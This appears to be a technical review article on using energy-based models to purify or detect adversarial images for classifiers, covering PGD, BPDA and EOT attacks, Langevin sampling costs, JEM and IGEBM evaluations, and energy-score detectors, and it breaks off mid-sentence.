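# Energy-based models as adversarial defences and the cost of sampling from them

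## Adversarial inputs, energy functions and Langevin sampling

An energy-based model (EBM) is a neural network that gives every possible input a single number, its energy, which is low for inputs that resemble the training data and high for inputs that do not. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to use such models to protect image classifiers from tampered images. One approach is to flag images with high energy, since a tampered image may have higher energy than a normal one. Another, called purification, uses the slope of the energy to move the image back towards normal data before it is classified. Purification takes many small steps one after another, and the early versions that worked needed more than a thousand per image. There have been doubts ever since about how much protection these defences give against an attacker who knows about them, and about how long a user has to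 wait for a result.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely perceptible change to an image could do this, and that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, but the network labels only one of them correctly.

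The attacker's changes must be limited, because otherwise he could replace the panda with a photograph of a bus. The usual limit is a perturbation size ε, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value, and the images within that limit form the ε-ball around the original. With ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale can become any value from 92 to 108. Some experiments limit the overall Euclidean length of the change instead. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after a named attack within a stated ε. Natural accuracy is the share it labels correctly when the images are unaltered and any defence is switched on.

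The attacker's knowledge matters as much as how much they may change the input. In the white-box setting, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the attacker has full access to the classifier, its weights and the defence. If the defence is randomised, the attacker knows the distribution it samples from but not the sampled values.

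The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier gets worse at naming the true class y. He starts from a random point in the ε-ball and repeats

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is a step size and Π clips any pixel that has strayed outside the ball. Take α = 2/255 and a pixel that starts at 100. If raising it increases the loss, it goes to 102, then 104, and reaches the edge at 108 after four steps. A fifth step would give 110, which Π cuts back to 108. All the other pixels move at the same time, each in whichever direction hurts the classifier. Against a classifier with no special training this is devastating: accuracy falls to virtually zero.

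Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave a reason to trust PGD as a test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five example images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture assumes that the gradient is informative, but a purifier can make it uninformative.

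The same paper turned the attack into a defence called adversarial training, which looks for weights that minimise the average of the worst loss within each ε-ball. In practice this means running PGD on every training batch and then updating the weights on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks tested. All the extra computation happens during training, and prediction still takes one forward pass. A defence that slows prediction therefore needs some other advantage over adversarial training. One possible advantage is that a purifier can be placed in front of an existing classifier, while adversarial training requires a new one. Another is protection against a wider range of changes, since adversarial training protects mainly against the kind used in training.

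### The energy and its gradient

An EBM turns its energy E(x) into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,  where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For a toy energy on the number line, E(x) = x²/2, Z is √(2π), about 2.51, and p is the bell curve. For images, nobody can compute Z. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each, so a direct sum would run over roughly 10^7,398 images, and an energy defined by a deep network offers no formula for the sum. This difficulty comes with a freedom that Song and Kingma (2021) stress in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*. Because the energy need not add up to any particular value, almost any network with a single output number can define it. Even an ordinary classifier can be used if its outputs are interpreted as energies.

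A defender can get by without Z. The ratio p(a)/p(b) equals exp(E(b) − E(a)), so energies are enough to rank two inputs by how normal they look. And the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the input, known as the score, is

∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x) − ∇ log Z = −∇E(x)

The second term vanishes because Z is the same for every x. So an image's probability rises fastest in the direction in which its energy falls fastest, and finding that direction takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

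### One Langevin step

Purification walks downhill, with some noise added. A Langevin step changes x to

x' = x − (τ²/2) ∇E(x) + τz

where τ sets the step size and z is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise, one number per pixel.

The toy energy x²/2 has gradient x. If a chain (a sequence of Langevin steps from one input) starts at x = 3, where the energy is 4.5, and τ = 0.4, then τ²/2 = 0.08 and the gradient term moves x by −0.08 × 3 = −0.24. If z is 0.5, the noise adds 0.2 and the new position is 2.96. If z is −0.5, the new position is 2.56. In a single step the noise matters about as much as the gradient's pull, but it averages out over many steps. The average position after k steps is 3 × 0.92^k, which is 1.30 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. By then the chain's position barely depends on where it started.

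A defender wants the chain to forget its starting point because that point includes the attacker's change. Song and Kingma state that, under some regularity conditions, the end point of the chain follows p exactly in the limit as the step size shrinks to zero and the number of steps K grows without bound. Real chains take finitely many steps of nonzero size. In the toy case, a chain with step τ = 0.4 settles into a bell curve with variance 1.04 instead of the correct 1. An accept-or-reject test can remove this error, but *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) notes that most researchers leave it out when τ is small.

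Sampling takes a lot of computation because each step is small. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020), the main early system of this kind, uses τ = 0.01 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which multiplies the gradient by 0.00005 at every step. It runs 1,500 steps.

Forgetting the input completely would make the defence useless, though, because a chain run for long enough would turn a cat into a truck, and the classifier would correctly label an image unrelated to the input. The method works because of a well-known flaw of Langevin sampling, which is that chains move very slowly from one region of low energy to another. Hill and colleagues rely on a period when the chain has removed the attacker's fine-grained changes but has not yet left the region of its class. Chains of up to about 100 steps are short-run, those of about 1,000 to 3,000 are mid-run, and those of 50,000 or more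 are long-run, although Hill and colleagues call 1,000 steps long-run.

### Training also needs chains

The energy has to come from somewhere, and the usual way of learning it involves the same sampling. Write θ for the network's weights. Training by maximum likelihood adjusts θ to make the training data as probable as possible, and here Z does get in the way, because it changes with θ. Song and Kingma show the way round. Differentiating log Z turns the impossible integral into an average over samples from the model itself, which leaves a loss gradient with two parts:

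(average of ∇θE over training data) − (average of ∇θE over samples from the model)

A step against this gradient lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of the model's current samples. Learning stops when the two averages are equal.

For example, let E(x) = (x − θ)²/2, which has its minimum at θ. Suppose θ starts at 0 and the training data average 2. The derivative of E with respect to θ is θ − x, which averages −2 over the data and 0 over samples from the model. The loss gradient is the difference, −2, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the minimum from 0 to 0.2, towards the data.

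Those samples have to come from chains, and every weight update requires new samples because it changes the energy. Running each chain to convergence would take far too much computation. Contrastive divergence, an older shortcut, starts each chain at a training example and stops after a few steps. In the toy case, a single step with τ = 0.4 from x = 2 reaches 1.84 on average, so the loss gradient is −0.16 instead of −2. The sample is still close to the training example, so the model learns almost nothing about where its energy is wrong.

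The common remedy is a persistent bank of samples. The trainer stores the end points of earlier chains and starts new chains from them, so sampling of a stored image continues across updates even though each run is short. In Hill and colleagues' version, the bank holds as many images as the training set, all initially pure noise. Each update draws a batch from the bank, runs 100 Langevin steps on it, uses the results as negative samples and puts them back. *Versatile Energy-Based Probabilistic Models for High Energy Physics* (2023) gives a variant that takes 95% of its starting points from the bank and 5% from fresh noise. It also penalises large energies, which is sensible because the loss depends only on the difference between two average energies, and both could otherwise grow large together.

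Even with a bank, training takes a lot of computation. Hill and colleagues make 150,000 weight updates with 100 Langevin steps each, which comes to 15 million steps in sequence, each over a whole batch. Shorter chains reduce the computation, but *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025), which describes long chains as extremely demanding, points out that models trained with very short ones do not settle on the data distribution when run for longer. Hill and colleagues found the same fault in images that look realistic after a short chain but turn garish and oversaturated after a long one. This may be tolerable for generating pictures, because the user can stop early. A defender who needs 1,500 steps to remove an attack cannot stop early, so shortening the chains in training can ruin the defence. Score matching avoids chains in training altogether by learning the gradient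 of the log-probability directly.

### Why a purifier can look stronger than it is

Most defences leave the network fixed and process every input in the same way. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) contrasts these static defences with ones that run an optimisation at prediction time. Purification is in the second group. If T(x) is the purified image and f is the classifier, the protected system computes f(T(x)). An attacker who runs PGD against f alone ignores the purification step. An adaptive attack accounts for both, so it needs the gradient of f(T(x)) with respect to the original pixels.

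That gradient is hard to compute through a Langevin purifier. The noise differs at every run, so a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. A chain of 1,500 steps, written out as one computation, also amounts to a network 1,500 times as deep as the energy model, and gradients tend to vanish or explode at that depth. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated. PGD then fails because it has no reliable gradient to follow, and the measured robust accuracy is high even though adversarial inputs still exist inside the ε-ball. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) finds the same two causes, randomness and repeated network calls, in a newer family of purifiers.

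Two techniques give the attacker a usable gradient again. The first, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), addresses the purifier's depth. The attacker runs the real purifier on the forward pass but replaces it on the backward pass with a simple function that behaves similarly. Because a purifier is meant to return nearly the image it received, the simplest replacement is the identity, whose derivative is 1. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and applies it to the original. This gradient is approximate, so the attack may need more steps, but many slightly inaccurate steps still increase the loss.

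Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles the randomness of a defence by running it several times at each attack step and averaging the gradients. This gives the attacker a direction that works against a typical run. For example, the attacker can purify the image fifteen times, take the classifier's gradient at each purified image, average the gradients and use the result to make one PGD step.

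These attacks are the main reason for caution about every robustness figure in this field. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. One of the seven was PixelDefend, a purifier whose inventors had dismissed an attack through the whole system as too hard to differentiate and too computationally demanding. BPDA reduced its robust accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. Another team, whose defence randomly resized images, had called a stronger attack on it "computationally impossible", but EOT reduced its robust accuracy to zero.

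By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen of these defences and circumvented them all using only known tools. The closest of the thirteen to a Langevin purifier is ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its original evaluation used BPDA but did not average over the defence's randomness at each step. Averaging over 40 random draws cut its accuracy from 35% to 15%. Calling an evaluation adaptive is therefore little evidence of its strength, which depends on whether the attack handled both the defence's depth and its noise, and on how many draws it used.

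Heavy computation makes this worse, since a slow defence is also slow to attack. Athalye and colleagues argue that robustness has not increased if an adversarial input takes ten seconds to find instead of one. But a researcher with limited computation may stop before the attack has reached full strength, and the published robustness then partly reflects that limit. *ADBM* (2024) illustrates the risk with diffusion purifiers, which clean images with a network trained to remove noise. When the attack used enough computation, adding more denoising steps made no significant difference to robustness.

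### Counting the cost

Randomness is also a problem for the defender, because a borderline image may be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next even without an attack. Hill and colleagues therefore run H independent chains, or replicates, from the same input and average the classifier's outputs. They found that the labels of many images were unstable with about ten replicates but stable with about 150. Averaging over enough replicates also helps avoid mistaking a chance misclassification for a successful attack.

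One prediction with K steps and H replicates thus takes about

H × K energy gradients + H classifier passes

where an energy gradient means one forward and one backward pass through the energy network, and a classifier pass is a forward pass only. With K = 1,500 and H = 150, the settings of Hill and colleagues, that is 225,000 energy gradients and 150 classifier passes for one small image. An adversarially trained classifier needs one pass. The attacker pays too: 50 PGD steps with 15 replicates each require over 1.1 million energy gradients per image, before any restarts. These counts do not convert directly into seconds, because a small energy network can be many times faster than a large classifier.

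The H replicates are independent, so with enough processors they can all run at once, as Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) point out for their own purifier in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*. But the K steps must run in sequence, because each one starts from the result of the last. Latency, the time from receiving an input to returning its label, is therefore at least K times the duration of one step. If a step took one millisecond, 1,500 steps would take 1.5 seconds, however many graphics cards the defender had.

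Extra hardware does raise throughput, the number of images finished per second. Hill and colleagues suggest spreading the frames of a video across many processors, so that labels come out at the full frame rate but with a fixed delay. That delay is harmless when sorting an archive of photographs, but not when a car has to brake for what is in the frame. Only fewer or faster steps can shorten it.

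## Classifiers read as energy models and the failure of short sampling

Two early energy-based defences, both from 2019, kept the delay short by running only ten Langevin steps per image. Each used a single network as both energy model and classifier. Their developers reported robustness close to that of adversarial training at some perturbation sizes and greater at large ones. In 2020 two other teams tested the defences independently and found that the ten steps added very little.

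### IGEBM: a separate energy for each class

Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, trained a network whose energy depends on both an image and a class label. Each CIFAR-10 image therefore has ten energies, one for each class, and the model classifies the image by picking the class with the lowest energy. Later papers call this model IGEBM.

In this defence, the defender samples before making that comparison. The defender starts ten chains from the received image, one for each class energy, and runs each for ten Langevin steps. No pixel may move more than 0.03 from its received value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The defender then compares the energies and picks the class with the lowest. This takes about 100 energy gradients and ten forward passes, but the chains are independent and can run in parallel, so the latency is only that of ten steps.

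To test the defence, Du and Mordatch ran 20 steps of PGD on the class energies, ignoring the sampling. Above ε = 13/255, IGEBM was more accurate than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. However, it classified only 49.6% of unaltered images correctly, so its accuracy at smaller ε was also low.

They also tried an attack that took the sampling into account, and it did worse than the one that ignored the sampling. An attacker who knows more about a defence can always fall back on the simpler attack, so the extra knowledge should never make an attack weaker. When it does, the gradients through the sampler are probably unreliable.

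### JEM: the energy inside an ordinary classifier

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) gives a plausible explanation for IGEBM's low accuracy. Each class energy has its own unknown constant Z, so comparing the energies directly can mislead. Suppose an image has energy 2 as a cat and 3 as a truck. Cat looks like the better answer because its energy is lower, but if log Z is 4 for cats and 1 for trucks, the log-probabilities are −6 and −4, and the image is more probable as a truck.

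Their own system, the joint energy-based model (JEM), avoids the problem by starting from an ordinary classifier. For an input x, a classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit and written f(x)[y]. The usual softmax formula turns the logits into class probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x)[y'])

where the sum runs over all classes y'. JEM uses the same logits to define a joint probability of image and label, with a single constant Z for all classes:

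p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z,  so  E(x, y) = −f(x)[y]

Adding up over the classes leaves the probability of the image alone:

p(x) = Σ exp(f(x)[y]) / Z,  so  E(x) = −log Σ exp(f(x)[y])

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the softmax formula, so the network still works as a normal classifier.

If a classifier with three classes gives a photograph logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The class probabilities are therefore 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The joint energies are −2, −1 and 0, and the energy of the photograph is −log 11.11 = −2.41. Adding 3 to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy to −5.41, which makes the photograph about 20 times as probable for a given Z. The ordinary classification loss does not depend on this shared shift, so JEM can use it to represent how normal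 an image looks.

The training loss has a part for each job:

L = −log p(y|x) + E(x) − E(x̂)

The first term is the standard classification loss. The other two are the usual loss for training an energy model, where x is the real image and x̂ is the end point of a Langevin chain. If x is the cat photograph above and x̂ has logits 3, 3 and 1, then E(x̂) is −3.76 and the loss is 0.41 − 2.41 + 3.76 = 1.76. The sample has a lower energy than the real photograph when it should have a higher one, so the next update pushes E(x) down and E(x̂) up.

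Grathwohl and colleagues split the loss this way because short chains give biased samples. The classification term needs no samples, so the bias does not affect it. With this split, JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a version that modelled the images of each class separately reached 30.1%. A standard classifier reached 95.8%.

Training was slow and fragile. Every weight update included 20 Langevin steps, and each step took about as much computation as a whole update of an ordinary classifier. Using so few steps required a persistent bank of 10,000 images. Chains started from fresh noise needed at least 80 steps, and those runs still broke down late in training. Runs with the bank regularly diverged too. Occasionally the trainer drew an image with unusually high energy from the bank, and its gradient outweighed those of the rest of the batch. Clipping the gradients and the energies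 did not help. Grathwohl and colleagues mostly restarted from a saved copy with a new random seed, or doubled the number of steps if the run was nearly finished.

### What JEM's first tests showed

As a defence, JEM runs a few Langevin steps from the received image and classifies the result. Grathwohl and colleagues tested it with 0, 1 and 10 steps, averaging the log-probabilities over five runs. With 10 steps, the five runs take 50 energy gradients and five classifier passes. Each step takes a lot of computation because the energy network is the classifier itself, which is large.

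Their attack was more thorough than the one on IGEBM. It ran 40 iterations of PGD from 20 random starts, computing gradients through the sampling steps and averaging them over five runs. Because this was slow, they attacked only 300 images. Robustness rose with the number of sampling steps. With ten steps, JEM approached the robustness of adversarial training at some perturbation sizes but stayed below it at many others. They expected longer chains to do better still, but attacking them required too much computation. They also attacked IGEBM through its sampler, and it remained more robust than JEM above ε = 12/255.

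They added two gradient-free attacks to check that PGD was not failing for lack of a usable gradient. Both did worse than PGD, so they concluded that the gradients through the sampler were sound. The result does not justify that conclusion, because gradient-free attacks are usually weak, and PGD can beat them and still fall far short of the best possible attack.

### Two independent re-tests

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard test called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published models. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, starting at 2ε and halving it when the loss stops rising. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth is a random search.

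At ε = 8/255, JEM's reported robust accuracy was 19.8% with no sampling, 41.8% with one step and 47.6% with ten. Croce and Hein found 6.4%, 8.2% and 9.9% for the same settings. In their test, ten steps of sampling raised JEM's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 27.8 in the original figures. At ε = 4/255, the gain was 5.4 points. The same test at ε = 8/255 lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

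Some of the error came from the weakness of the original PGD attack rather than from sampling, since the figure for JEM without any sampling also fell by two thirds. Croce and Hein made their adversarial images against JEM with no sampling steps and reused them on the versions with one and ten, so the new attack did not target the sampler.

Grathwohl and colleagues had run much the same experiment but concluded that a few steps could repair such images. The results probably differ because of how the images were made. Their software searched for the smallest change that would fool the network, which leaves an image barely across the border between two classes, where almost any small change can bring it back. An attacker with a fixed ε has no reason to stop at the border. Croce and Hein make a similar point about their own smallest-change attack, which they consider unsuitable for testing randomised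 defences. Against JEM with ten steps, that attack left 63% of the images correctly classified.

Hill and colleagues then tested whether more sampling steps would make the two models more robust. They attacked the base classifier using PGD at ε = 8/255, without accounting for the sampler, and compared no sampling with 10 and 1,500 steps. Each cell in the table gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy.

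| Model | No sampling | 10 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.8% / 9.3% | 90.9% / 12.6% | 75.5% / 23.8% |
| IGEBM | 47.1% / 32.2% | 48.9% / 36.7% | 48.7% / 37.5% |

Taking 150 times as many sampling steps raised JEM's robust accuracy by 11 points and lowered its natural accuracy by 15. Of the images it could still classify after 1,500 steps, it classified fewer than a third correctly under attack. IGEBM had most of its robustness before any sampling. The longer chains added 0.8 points, which is less than the margin of error because the 1,500-step tests used only 1,000 images.

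Even these figures overstate the robustness of both models, because they come from a weaker attack that ignores the sampler. Hill and colleagues did not run their stronger adaptive attack on JEM or IGEBM because it would have taken too much computation. Both networks are large, and sampling from them was up to 30 times slower than sampling from the small energy model that Hill and colleagues built.

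The easy attack was nonetheless at least as strong as the original attacks through the sampler, and sometimes much stronger. Hill and colleagues suspect that obfuscated gradients weakened the original attacks. A Langevin step contains a gradient, so an attacker who differentiates through ten steps needs second derivatives at each one, and these may be too erratic to guide the attack.

### Why the extra steps did not help

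Ten sampling steps are too few for any of these models. With ten steps, Hill and colleagues' own energy model, placed in front of an undefended classifier, had a robust accuracy of 0.01% against the same easy attack.

JEM has an additional handicap, which follows from its formula. The direction in which its energy falls fastest is

−∇E(x) = Σ p(y|x) ∇f(x)[y]

so every step raises the logits in proportion to their current class probabilities. Suppose an attack on the cat photograph swaps the first two logits, to 1 for cat and 2 for dog. The energy is still −2.41, so it gives no hint that anything is wrong. The next step pushes the dog logit up with weight 0.665 and the cat logit with weight 0.245. A short chain can therefore strengthen the attacker's answer. How often it does so in a real network depends on how far the gradients of the different logits overlap.

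Long chains fail for another reason. Hill and colleagues found that samples from both models drift towards oversaturated images, which a classifier cannot label reliably. This explains why JEM lost natural accuracy as well. Du and Mordatch had seen the same saturation in long runs and blamed it on sampling at too low a temperature, so that the gradient outweighs the noise.

JEM's settings fit that description. Its sampler adds noise of size 0.01 and multiplies the gradient by 1, which is 20,000 times the multiplier in a correct Langevin step with the same noise. Grathwohl and colleagues knew that this was no longer valid sampling but accepted it because it made training faster. They also noticed that recently started chains in their bank almost always looked like frogs and long-running ones like cars. A defender who runs such a chain for 1,500 steps from a picture of a cat cannot rely on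 the result still showing a cat.

IGEBM avoids the drift by keeping every pixel within 0.03 of its received value, which is why its natural accuracy held steady at 1,500 steps. But Hill and colleagues point out that the same limit restricts how much of an attack the sampler can remove. On the 0 to 255 scale, 0.03 is 7.65 levels, so if an attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 116, the sampler can lower it only to 108.35. More than half of the change remains however long the chain runs. At ε = 8/255, the sampler could undo nearly all of the change, but only if every pixel moved straight back to its original value, which the sampler has no access to.

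Hill and colleagues blamed the way these models had been trained, not the idea of reading a classifier as an energy model. They suggested that both defences might work if the models were trained so that long sampling chains still produce realistic samples, which is how they trained their own purifier.

### Cheaper and more stable training

Most of the work that followed on JEM tried to fix its training. Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *No MCMC for me*, removed the chains from it altogether. Their method, VERA, rests on another way of writing the constant Z:

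log Z = max over q of [ average of −E(x) under q + H(q) ]

Here q is any distribution over images and H(q) is its entropy, a measure of how varied its samples are. If there are only two images, with energies 0 and 1, then Z = 1 + e⁻¹ = 1.368 and log Z = 0.313. The bracket is 0 if q always picks the first image and 0.193 if q picks each image half the time. It reaches its maximum of 0.313 when q picks the first image 73% of the time and the second 27%, which are the probabilities that the energy assigns. Finding the best q therefore also gives a correct sampler.

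VERA trains a second network, a generator, to serve as q. The generator turns random noise into an image in one forward pass, and its training rewards low energy and high entropy. Entropy is the difficult part, and an earlier technique for it needed 28 sequential gradient computations per update. VERA replaces these with 20 weighted samples that a processor can handle in parallel.

This method trained JEM on CIFAR-10 2.8 times as fast as the official code, and no run diverged. Accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the original JEM's, but only when the classification term had 100 times its normal weight. With equal weights, accuracy was 76.1%. When used to detect unfamiliar images, the new energy separated CIFAR-10 from three other collections better than JEM's energy did, but it did worse than chance on celebrity portraits. The inventors wondered whether training with sampling chains has some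 benefit that their method loses.

None of this makes purification faster. The generator makes new images from noise and cannot clean an existing image, so a defender would still need to run a sampling chain at prediction time. The main experiments with VERA also did not include adversarial attacks.

Later variants of the joint model claimed better robustness. *JEM++* (2021) combined new training procedures with changes to the architecture and reported higher accuracy and faster, more stable training than JEM. It also reported state-of-the-art results on most of the tasks it tested, which included adversarial robustness. In *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, Yang, Su and Ji (2022) introduced SADA-JEM, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, to smooth the energy. It also leaves altered training images, such as flipped or shifted copies,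 out of the part of the loss that trains the energy. They reported that it beat JEM in robustness "by a notable margin". But JEM is a weak baseline. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 9.9%, and even three times that would be well below the 44% of plain adversarial training.

There is also some doubt about what the energy contributes to these gains. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) introduced another version, ST-JEM, whose training does not diverge and whose accuracy on images is higher. The paper attributed the higher accuracy to the training procedure rather than to the generative part of the model.

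## Detecting adversarial inputs by their energy

An energy function can also protect a classifier without any sampling. The defender computes the energy of each incoming image and refuses to classify those on the wrong side of a cut-off. This takes one forward pass through the energy network, or no extra computation if the energy comes from the classifier's own logits, as in JEM. The delay is far shorter than that of a 1,500-step sampling chain. A rejected image gets no label, however, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a car from reading a road sign.

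Detection works only if attacked images have unusual energies, and researchers have disagreed about whether those energies are too high or too low. The direction depends on which network computes the energy and which attack made the image. An attacker who knows about the detector's energy cut-off can usually make an image with a normal energy.

### Choosing a cut-off

A detector's detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacked images it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of normal images it rejects. Moving the cut-off to catch more attacks also makes the detector reject more normal images.

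A false positive rate of 5% is a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives a million images, one in 1,000 of them is an attack, and the detector catches 98% of attacks. It rejects 980 attacks and 49,950 normal images, so someone checking the rejected images would look through about 52 for every real attack. If one image in ten were an attack, about 69% of the rejected images would be attacks. With one in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the rejected images to be attacks.

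How well any cut-off can detect attacks depends on how far they shift the energy. Suppose the energies of normal images form a bell curve and an attack raises every energy by 0.3 standard deviations. A cut-off that rejects 5% of normal images then catches only 9% of attacks. If the shift is three standard deviations, the same cut-off catches 91%.

### An energy score for unfamiliar images

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) presents an energy detector designed for unfamiliar inputs, such as pictures of house numbers sent to a classifier that knows only animals and vehicles, and not for attacks. The detector applies JEM's energy formula to the logits of an ordinary classifier, without retraining it, and rejects images whose energy is too high.

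The usual alternative is to reject images whose highest class probability is low. But this probability stays the same when all the logits shift by the same amount, so it loses some of the information in them. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the highest probability was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The log of the highest probability equals the energy plus the highest logit. For a familiar image, the energy tends to be low and the highest logit high, so these effects largely cancel in the sum.

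They set the cut-off to accept 95% of normal CIFAR-10 test images and then tried six collections of unfamiliar ones. On average 33% of the unfamiliar images got through, compared with 51% when the detector used the highest probability. The results varied a lot, from 8% for one collection of cropped scenes to 53% for textures. (Their paper calls an accepted unfamiliar image a false positive, because it counts familiar images as the positives.)

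Further training considerably reduced the average share of unfamiliar images that got past the detector, to 3.3%. This training added a penalty whenever a normal training image had an energy above one limit or an image from a separate collection of outliers had an energy below another. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes energy scores as effective for detecting unfamiliar images. Unlike those images, however, an adversarial image has been chosen to manipulate the classifier's logits.

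### Which way an attack moves the energy

Hill and colleagues found that adversarial images tended to have slightly higher energy than natural ones under their own EBM. They took this as evidence that attacks move images away from normal data, which supports the case for purification. But such a small difference is of little use for detection, because most attacks would fall on the same side of the cut-off as normal images.

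Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found the opposite. They computed the energy from the logits of ordinary classifiers and attacked images from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, using 40 steps of untargeted PGD (which accepts any wrong label rather than aiming for a particular one) at ε = 8/255. The attack lowered the energy so much that the energies of attacked and normal images hardly overlapped, and more steps lowered it further.

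The reason is in the loss that PGD maximises. With JEM's definitions, the classification loss is a difference between two energies:

L = −log p(y|x) = E(x, y) − E(x)

PGD can therefore raise the loss by raising the energy of the image together with its true label, E(x, y), or by lowering the energy of the image alone, E(x). The cat photograph from the JEM example has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, which give an energy E(x) of −2.41 and a loss of 0.41. If an attack raises the dog logit to 6, the loss rises to 4.02 and E(x) drops to −6.02. If it lowers the cat logit to −2.7, the loss rises to 4.03 and E(x) rises to −1.33. Both attacks make the classifier predict "dog" with about the same loss, but the first lowers E(x) and the second raises it.

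Ordinary PGD follows the gradient of both terms of the loss. The term that lowers E(x) pushes the image in the same direction as a Langevin step on the classifier's own energy. This is another reason JEM's sampler can strengthen an attack.

Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, confirmed the fall under PGD and then tried other attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier. The direction changed with the attack:

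| Attack | Energy compared with normal images |
|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD | Much lower, with almost no overlap |
| Untargeted PGD with automatic step size (APGD) | Lower, with a slight overlap |
| Targeted version of APGD | Higher |
| Search for the smallest change that alters the label (FAB) | Higher |
| Random search (Square) | Almost the same |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) | Almost the same |

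A targeted attack minimises the loss for its chosen label, which reverses both signs, so it tends to raise E(x). CW works on the gap between two logits, and its loss has no separate term that raises or lowers E(x). A detector that rejects low energies would miss the targeted attacks in this table, one that rejects high energies would miss PGD, and both would miss most CW and random search attacks.

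The findings of Hill and colleagues and of Beadini and Masi can both be right because they concern different energies. Hill and colleagues trained their EBM separately from the classifier, on unlabelled images. An attacker who follows the classifier's gradient has no reason to lower that EBM's energy, and the perturbation probably raises it slightly by making the image less natural. Beadini and Masi studied the energy inside a classifier, which is computed from the same logits that the attack changes.

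The classifier's energy is also a poor measure of how normal an image is. Liu and colleagues point out that training on labels lowers the energy of the training images as a side effect. But ordinary training uses no samples from the model, so nothing raises the energy of the abnormal images that an attacker might produce. Mirza and colleagues similarly note that attacked images are "more likely" only under the model and lie outside the distribution of real data.

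For standard classifiers under untargeted PGD, the measurements show that the energy does not match the true density of images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) nonetheless assumes that adversarial images have high energy because they lie near or beyond the edge of the data distribution. That would follow if the energy matched the true density.

### A low-energy detector and its defeat

Beadini and Masi turned their finding into a detector that rejects any image whose energy is at or below a cut-off. They chose the cut-off on a validation set by maximising the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of normal images accepted, which gives the two rates equal weight however rare attacks are. The detector needed no other training and used logits the classifier already produced.

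| Images | Attack | Attacks detected | Normal images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | PGD, ε = 8/255 | 98.2% | 1.4% |
| Imagenette | PGD, ε = 16/255 | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | APGD, ε = 8/255 | 85.5% | 1.2% |

Beadini and Masi cite figures from another paper showing that two older detectors caught 92% and 94% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, with similar false positive rates. Their own detector did better and is simpler. Still, if one image in 1,000 were an attack, a false positive rate of 1.6% would mean that only about 6% of rejected images were real attacks. The detection rate also fell by 13 percentage points under APGD, a variant of PGD that was not designed to evade the detector.

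They then broke the detector themselves. Their attack, High-Energy PGD, maximises

L + λE(x)

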